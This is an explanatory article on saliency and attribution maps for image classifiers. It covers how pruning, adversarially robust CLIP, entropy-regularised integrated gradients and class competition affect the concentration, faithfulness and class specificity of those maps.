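Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually those closest to zero, to make it smaller. Suwal and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the network again. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% even after they had removed 70% of the weights, so a fall in accuracy can't explain the changes in the attribution maps.

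The Gini index rose with light pruning, peaking at about 10% for gradient maps and about 20% for integrated gradients. Faithfulness peaked at heavier pruning than the index did. Suwal and colleagues measured it by removing the highest-scoring pixels, filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels and recording the fall in accuracy. Gradient maps improved most at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients showed almost no gain up to 20%, where the maps were most concentrated, and improved most at 50–70%. By then the index had stopped rising, and the researchers saw background noise returning to the maps. The test is weakened by the fact that each level of pruning produces a different network. A heavily pruned network might simply tolerate missing pixels less well, which would steepen the fall in accuracy for any map.

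Suwal and colleagues did not change the target class, but they came closest when they analysed the visual patterns the network used for "parachute". In the original network, these were mostly brightly coloured canopies against clear sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the patterns increasingly included unrelated textures and water, and at 70% most patterns other than the strongest were mixed or irrelevant. This suggests that heavy pruning left the network with less distinctive evidence, but the analysis covers one class and relies on the researchers' judgement of example images.

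A second pruning study, *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared ordinary training, adversarial training and pruning in networks for American and German traffic signs. Pruning made the maps both more concentrated and more faithful. Adversarial training often made them noisier, especially because the images had a low resolution. This appears to conflict with the earlier results, but the choice of ε may explain the difference. Chalasani and colleagues found that some value of ε gave concentrated maps with little loss of accuracy, but other values may not. The traffic-sign study evaluated only concentration and faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether pruning or adversarial training made the maps more specific to the sign.

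### A robust CLIP moves the evidence

CLIP is a model that represents photographs and captions in a common space. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) trained a linear decoder to predict CLIP's representation of a photograph from the brain scan of a person looking at it. They then replaced CLIP with adversarially trained versions and changed nothing else. The decoder's accuracy at picking the right photograph from 982 rose from 20% to as much as 33%.

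To make an attribution map, Bok and colleagues covered small patches of the photograph and measured how much worse it then matched the decoder's prediction. On average, concentration hardly differed between standard CLIP and the robust versions. Entropy, divided by its maximum, was 0.991 for standard CLIP and 0.986–0.990 for the robust versions, and the Gini index was about 0.23 and 0.23–0.28, respectively. All of these Gini averages are below the 0.33 of uniform random noise. The differences were clearer when the researchers reduced the maps to coarser grids, which lowered the entropy of the robust versions but left that of standard CLIP nearly constant.

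The position of the evidence changed much more. Of the pixels in the brightest 1% of either the standard or the robust CLIP map, only 3–9% were in the brightest 1% of both. For the brightest 20%, the overlap was 23–31%. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.5% and 11%, so the maps were more alike than chance would predict, but a sharper version of the same map would have kept most of its brightest pixels. Comparing only the average Gini index would have missed most of this change.

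Bok and colleagues had no target classes to compare, but a similar test would keep the photograph and replace the brain scan with one recorded while the person looked at a different picture. If the map stayed the same, it would reflect the photograph and the image model more than the scan.

### Turning the temperature of a softmax

Training changes a network in many ways, whereas *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* has a setting that controls concentration directly. Like integrated gradients, the method moves in small steps from a black image to the photograph. At each step it divides the change in the output among the pixels, using weights that add up to one. If g_i is the gradient at pixel i, the weight is

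w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

This is a softmax over squared gradients, and τ is its temperature. The table shows the weights for three pixels with squared gradients of 9, 4 and 1.

| Temperature τ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 0.150 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.348 | 0.331 | 0.321 |

At a low temperature, the softmax assigns nearly all of the change to the pixel with the steepest gradient, while at a high temperature it divides the change almost evenly among the pixels. Its weights are the most even ones that still put a required amount of weight on pixels with large squared gradients. Myana and colleagues also prove that a higher temperature limits how much the weights can shift when the gradients change, which should make the maps more stable.

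They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000. Faithfulness and localisation were best at intermediate values, and a temperature of 3 worked well for several networks. At this setting, localisation was on average about 24% better than with the next-best method across eleven networks, but the average lead was 0.44% on ImageNet faithfulness tests, which use only the order of the pixels.

High temperatures resemble squaring in reverse. When τ is much larger than every squared gradient, the weight is approximately

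w_i ≈ 1/N + (g_i² − q)/(Nτ)

where N is the number of pixels and q is the mean squared gradient. Doubling τ then halves the differences between pixels but keeps their order. The Gini index of the raw scores approaches zero, while rank-based tests should settle on a constant value. Myana and colleagues nevertheless found lower faithfulness at high temperatures, perhaps partly because computers round off such tiny differences.

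### Target sensitivity and concentration in the same study

Myana and colleagues also measured class specificity, using FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds assembled from known parts. Their target-sensitivity test uses two other classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The map for each class should put more of its score on the parts that class shares with the bird than on the parts the other class shares. A class-agnostic map is the same for both classes, so it passes one comparison, fails the other and scores 0.5.

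The table combines averages from the published results. The averages for the Gini index and localisation cover ImageNet photographs and six networks, and those for target sensitivity cover FunnyBirds and three networks. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) uses weights proportional to squared gradients, without the softmax. Guided integrated gradients avoids pixels with steep gradients along its path, and blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image.

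| Method | Gini index | Localisation | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Entropy-regularised integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Ordinary integrated gradients was about as sensitive to the target as IDGI, although its maps were much less concentrated. Guided integrated gradients had the second-highest Gini index and the second-lowest target sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.03, but it would be 0.26 if the near-tie between IDGI and integrated gradients went the other way. With six methods and different images for the two measurements, a moderate relationship remains possible. A better experiment would measure target sensitivity at every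 temperature on the same images, which the published sweep of faithfulness, localisation, stability and noise did not do.

The localisation column gives the overlap between the annotated object and all pixels above a brightness threshold, averaged over many thresholds. If an object covers 10,000 pixels and a map has 100 bright pixels, all on the object, the overlap is 0.01. A very concentrated map therefore scores badly even when all its bright pixels are on the object, so IDGI's low score doesn't establish Myana and colleagues' suggestion that its bright pixels are noise.

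They also tested a version of their method that keeps the sign of each gradient, so that contributions in opposite directions cancel. Its overlap with the object rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but its insertion score, which measures faithfulness, fell for all six networks. Background pixels may influence the output in different directions along the path, and their scores would then cancel even if the network responds to them in the finished photograph.

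### Concentration is not a measure of noise

Myana and colleagues object to using concentration as a measure of noise. Removing faint, scattered background scores makes a map more concentrated, but so does putting the whole score on a few noisy pixels. Because entropy and the Gini index ignore position, the researchers propose measuring noise with a small filter that removes smooth variation between neighbouring cells and keeps abrupt differences. The noise score is the negative logarithm of the remaining variance, so a higher score means a cleaner map.

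They compared this score with five measures of concentration and compressibility across six methods and six networks. Its rank correlation with the Gini index was below 0.4, and its highest correlation with any of the five was 0.66. Its correlation with two measures of stability under small changes to the image was 0.91–0.93. Concentration and noise are different properties of these maps.

However, the noise score depends on the scale of the attribution scores. Dividing them all by ten raises the noise score by 2, although the picture is the same. The two stability measures also depend on scale, which may account for much of their close agreement with the noise score. The noise score's correlation with a third stability measure, which corrects for scale, was only 0.52–0.55, and it dropped to about 0.2 when Myana and colleagues left out their own method. Another weakness is that a perfectly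 even map would have no noise. The noise score kept improving as the temperature was raised, even after the maps had become less faithful, so optimising it alone would produce a blank map.

IDGI had the highest Gini index for five of the six networks, while the entropy-regularised maps had the lowest entropy for all six. The two measures may disagree partly because Myana and colleagues computed them on different versions of each map. They computed entropy on a greyscale picture, in which a score of zero probably becomes mid-grey whenever a map has negative scores. A mostly empty map would then look evenly filled, which is consistent with the result that all four methods that keep the signs of gradients had an entropy above 99% of the maximum.

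### Letting the classes compete for each position

Other experiments deliberately change class specificity. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) argue that attribution maps look unspecific mainly because each one explains a single logit. The network chooses a class by comparing logits, so evidence that raises all of them equally doesn't affect the choice, but it still appears in every class's map.

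Oh and Noh make a related point about class activation maps in *Beyond Softmax*. Suppose the map for "dog" gives 3 to the left half of the image and 1 to the right, and the map for "cat" gives 1 and 3. Adding 5 to the right half of both maps raises both logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The "dog" map is now 3 and 6, the "cat" map is 1 and 8, and both are brightest on the right. Two networks that always give the same probabilities can therefore have quite different maps.

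Walter and colleagues address the problem by making the classes compete for each position. The method works with existing attribution methods and has three steps:

1. Compute a map for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each position, apply a softmax to the scores of the different classes, with a temperature of 0.1. This gives each class a share of the position.
3. Multiply the target's original score by its share, and set the result to zero unless the share exceeds an equal division among the classes by at least 0.01.

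In the following example, "dog" and "cat" compete at four positions.

| Position | Original "dog" | Original "cat" | Share for "dog" | Final "dog" | Final "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's muzzle | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Cat's ears | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0 |

The overlap between the two maps falls from 0.78 to 0, and the Gini index of the map for "dog" rises from 0.27 to 0.68. With only two classes, the final maps can't overlap, because the two shares can't both exceed one half. Competition would separate even two maps of random noise, so a lack of overlap afterwards is not evidence of class specificity. If a method gives identical maps for both classes, competition leaves both maps empty.

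### What competition does to real maps

*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that competition improved the performance of 18 attribution methods on seven network architectures, by up to a factor of two. An earlier version of the work, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), gives detailed results for five methods on grids of four photographs. Its tests cover localisation, pixel insertion and weight randomisation. The localisation and insertion results do not include the Gini index, entropy or kurtosis.

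The localisation results still allow an estimate of how much the maps narrowed. Recall is the fraction of the target's photograph that a map highlights, and precision is the fraction of the highlighted area that lies on that photograph. Since the photograph fills a quarter of the grid, the highlighted share of the whole grid is roughly

0.25 × recall / precision

The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The areas are approximate because they come from averages over all images.

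| Method | Score on the right photograph, before | After | Highlighted area, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 58% | 27% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 47% | 10% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 29% | 9% |
| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 | 50% | 42% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 49% | 45% |

All five methods became more specific and highlighted less of the grid, but the two changes were not proportional. Integrated gradients gained almost as much specificity as Grad-CAM, while its highlighted area barely changed. Walter and colleagues blurred the maps before this test, which may have hidden some of the narrowing. Computing the Gini index of the unblurred maps before and after competition would show how much their concentration changed.

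The result for guided backpropagation is surprising because its maps for different classes usually look nearly the same. Small differences between the maps evidently favour the right photograph, and the softmax amplifies these differences. At a temperature of 0.1, a target that leads another class by 0.1 gets a share 2.7 times as large as that class's.

The grid test also suits the method unusually well, because the competing classes were exactly the four in the grid. On COCO's ordinary photographs of several objects, the share of attribution on the right object rose by only 0.04 on average. In tests that restored the pixels with the highest attribution first, competition raised ResNet-50's scores by 0.01–0.02 for the four methods other than integrated gradients. For a vision transformer, it lowered the scores of three of these four methods by 0.03–0.08 and left guided backpropagation's unchanged.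 Large gains in specificity therefore brought little or no gain in faithfulness.

### Earlier contrastive methods

The idea of comparing classes is older. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* included a contrastive version of its method, which subtracts a map of the evidence against the target from the target's map. Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation similarly subtracts a relevance map for the other classes. The subtraction leaves the evidence that favours the target.

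*CAPE CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble for Enhanced DNN Interpretation* (2024) builds the comparison between classes into the network's output by changing the softmax. For each class, the values of all image regions add up to the network's predicted probability. These probabilities add up to one across all classes, so a region can gain value for "dog" only if some region loses value for "dog" or another class. The resulting maps tend to highlight regions that distinguish the classes.

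Subtraction removes any evidence that two classes share equally, but competition can keep it if the set contains other classes. For example, a muzzle might have the same high score for huskies and beagles and a very low score for cars. When all three classes compete, each breed gets a share of about one half, which is more than an even share of one third, so the muzzle stays in both breeds' maps. When only the two breeds compete, one half is no more than an even share, so the muzzle disappears from both maps.

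### When removing shared evidence hides something

Removing shared evidence can only reduce the number of cells with a nonzero score, but it doesn't always make the map more concentrated. Suppose a dog's muzzle scores 8 and three patches of its coat score 1 each. If the muzzle is shared evidence and competition removes it, the scores become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the Gini index falls from 0.48 to 0.25. The index rises when the shared evidence is faint and widespread, such as background texture, but can fall when the shared evidence is the brightest part of the map.

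Whether the removed evidence mattered depends on what the map is meant to explain. In the linear model of husky and beagle logits, a map of the ears alone explains why the network predicted "husky" over "beagle", but not why the husky logit is 5, because the muzzle contributed 2 of that. The narrower map would mislead someone who wants to know why the network detected a dog at all.

The choice of competing classes is therefore part of the explanation. Walter and colleagues suggest three options: a set chosen for the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable classes. Under the third option, a husky might compete with a car, and the map would keep most of the features the husky shares with other dogs. Comparing the husky with a beagle would remove many of those features. Both maps could be accurate and differ greatly in concentration, so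 a researcher who reports a Gini index for such a map also needs to report which classes competed.

Removal tests can show that the evidence left in the map after classes compete matters to the prediction. On the project page for *Now you see me!*, removing a porcupine's class-specific features changes the network's prediction, and removing one ear of a cougar makes its prediction much less certain. These are selected examples, and they don't show that the network ignored the evidence that competition removed from the map. To check that, a researcher could delete the shared evidence from the image and record both the target's logit and its probability among the competing classes. In the husky example, deleting the muzzle would lower the logit from 5 to 3 and leave the probability of "husky" rather than "beagle" unchanged.
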